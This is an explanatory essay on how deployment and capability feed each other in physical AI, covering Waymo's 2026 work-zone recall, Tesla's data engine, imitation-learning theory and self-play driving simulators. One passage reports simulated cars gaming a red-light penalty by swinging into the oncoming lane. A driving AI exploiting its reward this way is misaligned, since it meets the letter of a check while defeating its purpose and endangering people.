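# How Deployment and Capability Feed Each Other in Physical AI

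## Capability, deployment and the loop between them

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the material world. Self-driving cars are the best-known example; others include warehouse robots and the machines that place parts on circuit boards. Progress has been uneven. In 2009, Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The cars took until mid-2025 to complete 100 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) counted more than 270 million such miles by the end of June 2026.

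People attribute slow years in physical AI to the machines' limited abilities or to obstacles to deploying them, and sometimes give both explanations for the same cars. When Waymo passed 100 million miles, the trade newsletter Driving Vision News (2025) judged that the software was adapting quickly to new cities and that regulation and logistics were perhaps the bigger obstacle to growth. Nine months later, a Waymo car carried a passenger named Elliot Slade through a closed freeway work zone in the San Francisco Bay Area, at highway speed and with police in pursuit, by his account. "These are not ready for highways," he wrote in a post quoted by SFist (2026).

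Whether capability or deployment is holding physical AI back matters to anyone forecasting takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative effects. A legislature can quickly lift a ban on self-driving cars, but that won't help a car that can't recognise a traffic cone. The two limits are also hard to separate, because these machines improve partly through use. A robot may remain incompetent because it hasn't been deployed.

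### What the terms mean

Capability is how well a system performs a task under stated conditions, with its present software and hardware. The conditions matter because a system that works under some can fail under others. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) studied two new machines in the factories of a large computer maker. One used a small camera to find metal patterns on circuit boards. It worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, and engineers who investigated found that it was failing on light yellow boards. The factory had sent them only green sample boards, and nobody had thought to specify colour as a condition.

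Deployment is the use of a system for real work in real conditions, rather than in testing, staged practice or simulation. A system is capability-limited when it is held back because it cannot yet do the task well enough. It is deployment-limited when it can do the task well enough but rules, cost, supply or trust hold it back.

California's treatment of self-driving trucks shows how hard the second condition is to establish. Until April 2026 the state barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, according to The Robot Report. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that Texas and Arizona already had rules for testing and deploying them. Better software could not have put such a truck on a Californian road. But the ban alone does not make the trucks deployment-limited, because they must also have been able to drive well enough, and the ban is not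 evidence of whether they could.

The deployment feedback loop connects capability and deployment. Using a system produces experience, which improves the system, and the operator then uses the improved system more. The loop works best across a fleet, a group of vehicles or robots that run shared software and pool their experience.

### One turn of the loop

Slade's ride came in the same week as a series of similar failures, and Waymo's response to them is a fair example of the loop. The dates come from the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The filing does not cover how Waymo labelled data or retrained its software in this case, so the account of those steps is based on the company's general descriptions of its process.

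The loop starts with deployment. On April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones a total of six times. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said its software had either failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving on May 19 and told FOX Business that it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*).

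Nobody can learn from any of this unless the car has logged what its sensors detected and how it responded. The recorder defined in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, covers only the 30 seconds before a collision. It would not record a car speeding through a work zone without hitting anything, so an operator that wants to learn from near misses has to keep much fuller logs of its own.

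Waymo then has to find the useful minute among millions of miles of driving a week, most of them uneventful. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a program called the Critic that searches the driving record for poor behaviour, with feedback from riders and local communities as a second source. Automatic labelling software sorts the extracted data. For a work zone, that would mean marking which objects are cones, which sign closes the ramp and where the open lane runs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that Waymo also generates a better alternative to what the car did and uses the corrected behaviour as a training example. Retraining on such examples succeeds only if it changes how the software handles closures in general, not just those thirteen.

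Waymo tests the new version in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. In a replay of a recording, the other vehicles don't respond to what the car does, so the replay is a weak test of a new manoeuvre. The new version then goes through a separate safety review. In an earlier, simpler case, Waymo's cars had trouble with very heavy fog in a San Francisco neighbourhood, and Waymo ran the same scenario on a newer release to confirm that the software could now drive through it.

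The loop is complete once updated cars return to roads where they can meet another unforeseen closure. Waymo began sending out the work-zone update on June 16 and had it on every driverless vehicle by June 29, six weeks after the Bay Area events. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, almost none of which had driven into a work zone in the thirteen events. Freeway operations began to resume on June 25, and passengers began getting their freeway routes back in late July, starting in Phoenix (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo is bringing freeway routes back, starting with Phoenix*).

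### What use produces

It is tempting to call all of this "data", but use yields at least three different things.

One is data in bulk, the millions of ordinary miles from which a model learns how traffic normally behaves. Part of the data's value comes from the system itself having done the driving. Recordings of human drivers are a poor substitute for these on-policy data, which come from situations that the system's own actions brought about. For example, few people steer between the cones into a closed lane, so recordings of human driving will contain little about how to get out again.

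Edge cases are rare situations that the system has seldom or never met. The number it encounters does not grow in proportion to mileage. It may meet several in its first week on the freeways of a new city and none in another million miles on the same streets. Waymo made this point as early as 2016 in *A record month in miles*, which described driving challenges that might come up only once in a lifetime.

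The last is operational learning, which improves how a service is run (remote help, maps, maintenance, procedures) without changing the model. Waymo's work-zone remedy included some of this alongside new software. The company changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and made more remote assistance available to any car that entered one anyway. Years earlier, first responders had asked for a way to switch a stopped car to manual and move it, and Waymo built one.

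The events of spring 2026 also suggest the limits of operational learning. After the Phoenix events, Waymo lifted its first freeway restrictions once it had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. A month later, its cars entered work zones in the Bay Area, this time by driving between cones. Two clusters of events are thin evidence, but it looks as though knowing where the closures were did not make up for failing to recognise one on the road, and the second remedy changed the software itself.

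### Grades of use

"Use" covers everything from a car circling a private track to a taxi with no one in the driver's seat, and much of the disagreement about the loop comes from different views of which of these count as deployment. Simulation is outside this range because no machine moves.

| Kind of use | What happens | Who must catch a mistake | Real work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged practice | The machine drives a closed course or repeats a task that engineers have set up | Engineers on site | No |
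| Supervised testing | The car drives public roads so that its maker can assess it | A safety driver at the wheel | No |
| Driverless testing | The same, with no safety driver | Nobody in the vehicle | No |
| Supervised service | The car takes someone where they want to go | A human at the wheel | Yes |
| Driverless service | The car carries passengers or goods | Nobody in the vehicle | Yes |

Supervised service is the hardest row to classify. A commuter who lets the car steer on the way to the office gets real work out of it in real traffic, but takes over when things look bad, so there may be no record of what the software's mistake would have led to. Miles driven this way are supervised miles. Driverless miles are driven with no human in the vehicle responsible for the driving, and Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only".

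California law defines deployment differently, as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme, whether or not the vehicle needs a driver. Whether a vehicle counts as deployed therefore depends on its permit. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes three steps for manufacturers: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and full deployment. Manufacturers must log test miles to move from one step to the next. The maker of an ordinary car needs at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads before it can apply to deploy, while the maker of a heavy truck needs 500,000 with a driver and another 500,000 without. The rules therefore limit deployment until manufacturers provide evidence of capability, which they gather partly by using the vehicles on public roads.

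A company can also be at several steps at once. In April 2026, Waymo was running a driverless taxi service in Austin while testing on the city's freeways and at its airport with safety drivers, the company told Axios for *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). Whether Waymo had reached driverless service therefore depended on the road, even within Austin.

### Where the idea came from

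Economists studied this loop long before robotaxis existed. Growth models of the 1950s assumed that technology improved simply with the passage of time. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and proposed instead that progress depends on experience, an idea he called learning by doing. Arrow's evidence was mixed, according to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. Theories of learning suggested that people learn by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones. But in aircraft factories, the labour needed for each airframe fell steadily as more were built, suggesting that repetition did teach. People have much the same argument about whether a self-driving car gains more from another million routine miles or from a dozen unusual ones.

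Arrow described learning by the people who make a product, and Nathan Rosenberg added learning by the people who use it. *Learning by using* (1983) focuses mainly on the minor improvements that determine how much productivity growth a great invention delivers. In Rosenberg's jet-engine example, which von Hippel and Tyre repeat, maintenance may cost only 30% as much after a decade of use as it did at first. Much of that would now count as operational learning.

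Von Hippel and Tyre then asked whether anyone had to use the machines to learn these things. The two factory machines they studied had 27 diagnosed problems in the field, and 22 of these surprised both users and developers. In 15 of the 22, the information needed to prevent the problem already existed when the engineers designed the machine, and in ten of those the engineers had it in their own laboratory. For example, they knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape because solder would have made the lab subject to hazardous-materials rules. In the factory, the components slid off the mounds of paste. The causes of the other seven problems arose only after installation. In one case, engineers elsewhere in the plant thinned a plastic coating on the boards for unrelated reasons, and a laser inspection machine began to misread the surface.

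The sample is small, covering only two machines at one company. With perfect foresight, the engineers might have caught 15 of the surprises, but no amount of preparation with the factory as it then stood would have caught the other seven. In practice, even the 15 would have been hard to anticipate, because a circuit board has many properties besides its colour, including weight, flexibility and chemical composition, and the engineers had no way of knowing which one would matter.

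Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, applied the idea to cars in October 2015, at the launch of the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system. "When one car learns something, they all learn it," he said, as reported in *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015). Each driver using the system became in effect an "expert trainer". Tesla collected data from cars using automated steering and lane changes, trained its algorithms centrally, tested them and put them into a later software update. The cars did not learn individually, so Musk's remark is a little misleading if taken literally. But he was right that improvements could be copied. A software update can go to every car in the fleet, whereas a mechanic who works out a better way to service an engine has to teach the next mechanic. The drivers were all at the wheel, so the experience Musk was praising came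 from supervised service.

### Three views of the loop

People who agree that the loop exists still disagree about how much depends on it. One view is that machines must learn physical skills in service, because only real work (only driverless work, by Waymo's account) exposes them to the situations they have to master. Another is that developers can build these skills beforehand through simulation, staged practice and models trained on other data. Waymo (2026) also offers some support for this view, describing software "mastering complex scenarios long before" meeting them on public roads. A third view is that the distinction between capability limits and deployment limits is a poor one, because a machine's performance depends on the roads, rules, maps and remote staff around it, and these also determine whether anyone can deploy it.

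## The view that physical skill must be learned in service

Waymo holds the strongest version of this view. In December 2025, it wrote that "there is simply no substitute for this volume of real-world fully autonomous experience," and ruled out simulation, data from human-driven cars, and runs with a test driver on board as substitutes. It repeated the claim in 2026 as the last of its ten lessons, arguing that a self-driving system "only truly matures when it is solely responsible for the driving task" because driving alone reveals new situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over."

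Neither post gives an example of smoothing over, but suppose a delivery van starts to edge out of a side street and a careful test driver brakes early. The log shows a safe stop, but nobody learns whether the software would have braked, or what the van would have done if the car hadn't braked. People outside the car may also act differently when they can see someone at the wheel. A simulator also smooths things over, because its pedestrians' behavior comes from its makers or its data, and a habit that nobody has recorded is unlikely to appear.

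In Waymo's view, a company cannot reach driverless service just by accumulating supervised miles, a route it calls a "false summit". Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, believes that cars needing human supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis, according to the notes to Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2026).

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Waymo's cars had no driverless experience before their first driverless mile, so something else must have made them good enough to attempt it. Waymo says it used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving. A more defensible version is that other methods can make a car good enough to start, but only driverless service will make it reliable enough to operate widely.

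### Waymo's two loops

Waymo's system has three main parts. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator produces artificial traffic for it to drive in, and the Critic grades the driving. Waymo derives all three from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. One component of the model combines camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) signals for quick reactions. A slower component, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane past the fire is clear.

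Waymo's "Teacher" models are too big to run in a car or to simulate and grade hundreds of millions of miles, so the company trains smaller "Student" models to reproduce what they do. On the road, a separate layer of software checks each path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

The inner loop runs entirely in simulation. The Simulator sets up a scene, often by altering a real one. For example, Waymo can type in a change of weather or time of day and get matching camera and lidar signals. The Driver acts, the simulated traffic responds, and the Critic evaluates the result. Reinforcement learning then rewards good driving and penalizes bad driving, which makes the rewarded actions more likely. Nobody gets hurt in simulation, so this training can run at enormous scale, and the Critic reviews tens of billions of simulated miles.

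The outer loop starts with driving on the road. A Student version of the Critic flags driving to be corrected, and the corrected examples become training data. The Critic then checks in the Simulator that each fix works, and a safety review follows before release. The work-zone failures of spring 2026 set off one pass through this loop.

Using the Critic both to find faults and to confirm that they are fixed is a possible weakness. If the Critic can't recognise some kind of bad driving, it will miss it in both the logs and the Simulator. The Driver and Simulator could share this gap, since all three come from the same underlying model. Complaints from riders and local communities offer some protection because they come from outside the system, but they arise only when cars are in service.

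Waymo's case for learning in service rests on the outer loop. The inner loop complicates that case because the Driver also has sole control there and must deal with the results of its actions. In the same list of lessons, Waymo credits simulation with uncovering some of the rarest events before its cars meet them on the road. The company doesn't say how much each loop contributes, and that figure would do the most to settle whether skill must be learned in service.

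### Tesla's data engine

Tesla also believes in learning from real roads, but it uses miles that Waymo would discount, including those that customers drive themselves. The difficulty is choosing among them, because Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, Teslarati reported, far more than the company could store.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's AI work, devised a way to choose training data. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, gives the example of a network that is poor at recognising tunnel exits. Engineers first collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples and train a small classifier, called the trigger, on them. The trigger uses the intermediate output of the network already running in the car, so it needs little extra computing power.

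Tesla can send the trigger to customers' cars over the air without changing the driving software. The trigger then scores what the cameras record. If the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the images with details such as location, speed and steering angle. Engineers can add conditions, such as limiting a car to keeping one example every 30 minutes or requiring that the driver has just switched off an automated feature. Staff review and label the uploads, train a new network on the enlarged dataset and send the network to the fleet. Karpathy says a trigger for cobbled streets could start gathering images within minutes.

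By 2021 this was working on a large scale. Karpathy told a computer-vision conference that his team had developed more than 200 triggers over four months (TechTalks, *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar*, 2021). Some fired when the radar and a camera disagreed, others at tunnel entrances or at cars with objects on the roof. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the team repeated the loop seven times and ended up with a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects.

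People could not label that much by hand. In a presentation covered by CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021), Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, said the company was building software to do most of the labelling. Labelling software has an advantage over the network in the car because it works on a finished clip and can use what happened later in the clip to identify an indistinct shape.

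Tesla also tested new networks in "shadow mode". The network perceives the road and makes predictions in a customer's car but, according to NVIDIA, does not control the vehicle. Engineers can then compare its output with what the driver did.

Elluswamy now leads Tesla's AI team, and two of his talks show how the engine has changed. Much of the 2021 work concerned perception, such as where other cars were and how fast they were moving. Tesla has since moved to a single network that takes in raw video and outputs steering and acceleration. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy listed three ways of picking clips for it: explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. The rare events he showed came from ordinary manual driving. He said Tesla could not easily stage them because it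 would have to reproduce the scene and the speed of every vehicle in it.

His 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, described how Tesla fixed one failure. A Tesla passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the clip with newer software and confirmed that the car now gave the pedestrian more room. The replay runs in a simulator that Tesla trained on the same fleet recordings. The simulator takes the recent past and an action, and generates what all the cameras would see next. Even bad driving is useful for training it, because it is trained to predict the consequences of actions. Tesla also uses the simulator for reinforcement learning, so the company now has something like Waymo's inner loop as well as its outer one.

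The two companies differ mainly in how they find out about mistakes. Most of Tesla's evidence comes from cars with a person ready to step in, although it also runs a driverless taxi service in three Texan cities. This evidence is clearly limited in shadow mode. If the network would have steered two degrees further left than the driver, the comparison records a disagreement, but the car follows the driver, so nobody sees what would have happened if it had followed the network. Elluswamy acknowledged the wider problem in 2025, saying that a model trained on recordings of drivers can look amazing when tested on more recordings and still not drive well.

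He said in 2026 that Tesla had no Chinese data at all when it first shipped its self-driving software to China. This is awkward for the view that physical skill must be learned in service, because it means software can arrive in an unfamiliar country with useful skills it did not learn there. Customers in China had to supervise the software, though, so this is not evidence about driverless service.

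### Who benefits from the claim

Waymo and Tesla each treat the kind of experience they have the most of as the most important. Waymo says nothing can replace driverless miles, which it has, while Elluswamy describes Tesla's access to its customers' driving as a "huge advantage". Elon Musk estimated in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of data (Electrek, *Elon Musk moves goalpost again*, 2026). That estimate also favours a company with a very large fleet.

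Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had published its ten lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and rivals to adopt also play to its biggest advantage, its head start.

The claim could still be true, and these two companies know more about the subject than almost anyone, but their evidence is mostly testimony. A direct test would train two versions of the same Driver, one with the driverless logs and one without, and compare them on situations new to both. Waymo's two posts and Elluswamy's two talks report no such test.

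### Why copying an expert can fail

A more general argument comes from researchers who had no fleet to promote. It concerns imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, a developer records the situations an expert met and the actions the expert chose, then trains a model to predict the action from the situation. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

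As with the closed freeway lanes, the recordings show little about getting out of difficulties, because experts seldom get into them. When the policy makes a small mistake, it may end up in a situation the expert never encountered, where it is more likely to make another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp can leave it facing a view that no demonstration covered.

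*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the expected number of wrong decisions a policy makes in a run can reach the order of eT², where T is the number of decisions in the run and e is the chance that the policy chooses wrongly in a situation from the expert's own runs. The policy might first go wrong at any of T points, each with a chance of about e, and a first mistake can spoil up to T decisions. Multiplying the three gives e × T × T.

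Suppose a policy departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions (e = 0.0001) and each run has 1,000 decisions (T = 1,000). If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, the policy would make eT = 0.1 errors per run, or one every ten runs. With errors growing as eT², it would make 100 per run, a tenth of its decisions.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

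1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the policy got into with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

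The policy can now train on data from the situations its own actions lead to. If its error rate in those situations is e, and the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the expected extra cost is at most ueT. With u equal to 1 and the same values of e and T, this bound is 0.1.

Both 100 and 0.1 are worst-case bounds, not forecasts for a given car. Errors can still reach the same order of magnitude as the larger bound. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model has to predict each item in a sequence from its own previous output. With the same values, the formula for that example gives about 47 errors per run. In many real tasks, it is much easier to recover from an error. A car that drifts ten centimetres off the centre of its lane still sees a familiar road and can steer back.

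The smaller figure also depends on the policy being able to recover from its mistakes. A collision may be impossible to recover from, in which case u can be as large as T and the bound goes back up to 100. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for the most serious mistakes. The error rate e also measures slightly different things in the two formulas. One error in 10,000 may be much harder to achieve in the situations a policy's own mistakes create than on an expert's runs.

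In one experiment, the policy learned to steer a kart in a video game, on a track floating in space. With behaviour cloning, extra laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off at all after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the recordings did not show what to do when standing right next to it.

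This theory helps in judging the companies' data. Shadow mode estimates e on human drivers' runs, and in the worst case software with a low e there can still drive badly on its own. Supervised service gives better data because the software gets itself into a situation and the person who takes over shows how to get out, much as the expert does in DAgger. However, the takeover also cuts the mistake short. Driverless logs record the whole mistake, but nobody is there to show the right response, so Waymo has to generate one.

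### When demonstrations are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap between eT² and eT can vanish. Ross and colleagues take the error rate e as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how small it becomes when a policy learns from n complete demonstrations. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to how unlikely it rated the expert's action.

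With this loss, the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a run shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the run is. Longer runs offer more chances to go wrong, but longer demonstrations also contain more to learn from, and the two effects cancel. The error rate per decision is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(nT), which turns eT² into T/n. This grows linearly with T, as with DAgger.

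The proof relies on the fact that the policy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. A developer can therefore estimate the chance of a first disagreement from the expert's recordings, without letting the policy drive.

The result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, no interactive method can do better than cloning in every case. In tests on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the clones did not get noticeably worse as runs got longer. But the experts were neural networks, and Foster and colleagues gave each clone the same architecture as its expert. In a bracket-matching task, where longer runs required a more complex expert, the clones did get worse.

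Human drivers probably don't meet these conditions. They may respond to things a car's sensors miss, and a given network may be unable to represent their driving exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues report in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) that errors can start to multiply again when a model cannot represent the expert. Foster and colleagues themselves expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem. In one of their constructed cases, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but a learner that is allowed to try can easily learn to correct a bad first move with its second.

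A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a clone will nearly always be slightly off, whereas a model choosing a chess move can match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over to continuous actions like this. For simple, smooth policies, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, which is far worse than eT². This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. In an unstable system, no method that learns only from watching the expert is guaranteed to avoid it.

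Foster and colleagues measure the cost of expert data in whole demonstrations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labelled moments instead, and proves that by this measure interactive learning can beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. This is closer to a fleet operator's position, because the operator already has the driving data and pays to have a few flagged seconds examined.

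### Whether the experience has to come from service

On balance, the theory still favours giving a policy experience of its own mistakes, at least for driving. That experience need not come from service. Ross and colleagues collected it in video games, and Waymo's inner loop produces on-policy data without putting a car on the road.

A developer may not even need recordings of the policy's own mistakes. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two simple techniques can prevent the exponential growth in errors. The first, which works when the system is stable, is to have the policy carry out a short sequence of actions before it takes a new observation. The second is to add random disturbances while the expert is demonstrating, so that the recordings include recoveries. On a simulated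 humanoid, this was more reliable than DAgger. A car developer could do the equivalent without deployment, by having a skilled driver practice on a closed track while a device keeps nudging the steering.

Whether a skill must be learned in service depends largely on how well the developer knows how the world will respond. The exponential result of Simchowitz and colleagues assumes a learner that does not know how the system reacts to its actions. A learner with that knowledge can avoid the problem, although doing so may take a great deal of computing. An accurate simulator supplies this knowledge, and engineers can provide much of it for tyres and brakes. They know far less about what a cyclist will do when an empty car hesitates at a junction, and they will struggle to find out until such cars are in service. Waymo's claim is most convincing for skills that depend on reactions like the cyclist's.

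## The view that capability can be built before deployment

Some people think developers can build physical skill before deployment, because a training example is equally useful whether or not it comes from a paid ride. A machine needs varied experience, including experience of its own mistakes, and commercial service is only one source of it. Service may not even be a very good source, because most driving is routine and an operator can't arrange for its fleet to meet a wrong-way driver. A developer who can create that situation on demand, let the software fail, and try again with the other car going a little faster should make quicker progress than one who waits for it to happen.

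A small experiment in *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, supports the emphasis on variety. The Xiaomi team trained the same camera-based planner on three sets of example routes and scored it out of 100 on a standard test. The planner scored 93.92 when trained on routes that human drivers had taken, and 93.61 when trained on routes from a policy that had learned to drive in simulation. A recording of a human shows only one way through each scene, but the team could give the simulated driver new destinations to generate more routes. Adding those routes raised the score to 94.41, above the score from human routes, though the differences are small.

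### Learning to drive among copies of itself

In self-play, a learner practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. The method has produced superhuman players of Go and chess. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to driving. The paper's simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 road users on a synthetic street map and gives each one a destination. A single neural network controls them all, including the cyclists and pedestrians. It earns reward for reaching destinations and loses reward for things like collisions, running red lights and harsh braking. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No road user can observe another's weights, so the network has to cope with neighbours it can't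 predict.

The network receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, along with points marking the lanes and road edges. Using this data instead of images helps the simulator run 360,000 times faster than real time. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, nearly four times the driverless distance Waymo had covered by mid-2026, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted rate of less than $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. Training skips up to 80% of the simulated experience because the chosen action turned out about as well as the network had predicted, leaving little to learn from.

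Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the finished network on three outside driving tests, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best specialised system on each without having trained on any of their data. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from recordings of real streets. In nuPlan the network had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the researchers attributed all of them to faults in the test or to other road users. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged five of those to be avoidable and the network's fault.

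These results can't show that a car is safe enough to send out alone, because the whole Waymax test amounts to less than 4,500 km, in scenes of under 100 metres each. Nor can the collision rate be fairly compared with that of human drivers, since the scenes include awkward merges and turns, and the scripted cars sometimes swerve into the car under test. On the road, five avoidable collisions in 4,500 km would be a very poor record, as American drivers average about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes.

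In a longer test, a simulated driver covered more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. The other road users were copies of the same network, set to prioritize safety, which made the test easier.

Following the recipe is not easy. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained much smaller networks on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a car. On one set of CARLA routes, their two networks scored about 30, compared with Gigaflow's 93, although the better one hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. In their simulator, a red light was a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for crossing it. Some cars learned to go around the line by swinging into the oncoming lane.

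Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) had more success in *TerraZero*. They took only the road layouts from real logs, then filled the streets with parked cars, crash scenes, construction zones and jaywalkers. One of their policies ranked first on both the standard nuPlan test and a set of rarer, more interactive scenes. Waymo had trouble with construction zones in spring 2026, but this kind of simulator gives the policy each object's position, so a policy can practise driving round a work zone without learning to recognise one.

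### From simulated traffic to a real street

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and left out most of the perception problem. They say both limitations need attention before anyone can claim self-play works in the physical world. Later projects have started work on them.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, dealt with perception by drawing the simulated street as a driver would see it, with plain boxes for vehicles and flat strips for lanes. They then used a version of DAgger in which the expert is another network, trained by self-play and given exact positions. This expert can label every situation the learner gets into, without paid human labelers. Finally, the team retrained only the part of the learner that interprets images, so that it could work with real camera pictures. In a photorealistic simulator, the result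 scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same planner trained on human routes. The gain was modest, but driving kept improving with more self-play.

The Xiaomi team went further and put a policy trained by self-play into a small fleet of real cars. Driving logs supplied the starting scenes and destinations for training, but the policy was not trained to imitate human drivers. Other software in the cars detected traffic and mapped the road. The team demonstrated the system on a crowded city street. This is evidence that driving learned in simulation can work among real people, though it falls far short of a safety record.

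### Scenes no car has met

A simulator that reconstructs recorded drives has trouble once the simulated car leaves the recorded route, because no camera captured the view from its new position. A learned world model, the kind of simulator Tesla trained on its fleet recordings, generates the missing view.

Waymo's version, announced in February 2026, starts from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar signals as well as camera images. Engineers can change what the car did in a recorded drive, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road users and traffic lights, or create a new scene from a typed description. Waymo has generated a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating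 furniture. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam or phone video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

This is probably the best answer to the complaint that a simulator contains only situations its makers' cars have encountered. Much of the variety comes from video that other people recorded, so Waymo doesn't have to deploy a car to get it. But a simulated scene can look convincing and still get behaviour wrong. Both the elephant's lidar signals and the way it moves when a car approaches are inferred from video. Waymo's announcement shows the scenes but gives no figure for how much better its cars drive as a result.

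### Robots that learn to walk in simulation

Legged robots are the best example of learning before deployment, and they rely heavily on domain randomisation. A simulator never has the physics exactly right. Suppose it sets the friction of a floor at 0.8 when the real figure is 0.6. A robot dog trained only at 0.8 may learn a gait that slips on the real floor. The developer therefore draws a new friction value for every simulated run, perhaps from 0.4 to 1.2, and does the same for the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the delay in its sensors.

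If z stands for one such set of values, and R(π, z) for the reward that a policy π earns under them, training looks for the policy with the highest average reward over the whole range:

maximise E[R(π, z)] over π

Because the robot can't measure z directly, it has to move in a way that works across the range or work out z from how its body responded to the last few steps. If the real floor falls inside the range, it is effectively one more draw.

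Sisask and colleagues trained simulated cars while multiplying every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. They then moved the cars to CARLA, which has more complicated vehicle dynamics. Cars trained without that variation steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress there.

The method has also worked on a physical four-legged robot. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained the robot's controller entirely in simulation and then ran it on the robot without further training. The robot had no camera and relied on sensing its own joints and body. It still coped with mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which were in the simulation.

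Even Goldberg (2025), a prominent sceptic, agrees in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, though he argues that it is unreliable for handling objects. Two-legged robots are harder because they have more joints and more contact with their surroundings, so a small error can cause a fall in more ways.

### Paying people for the experience

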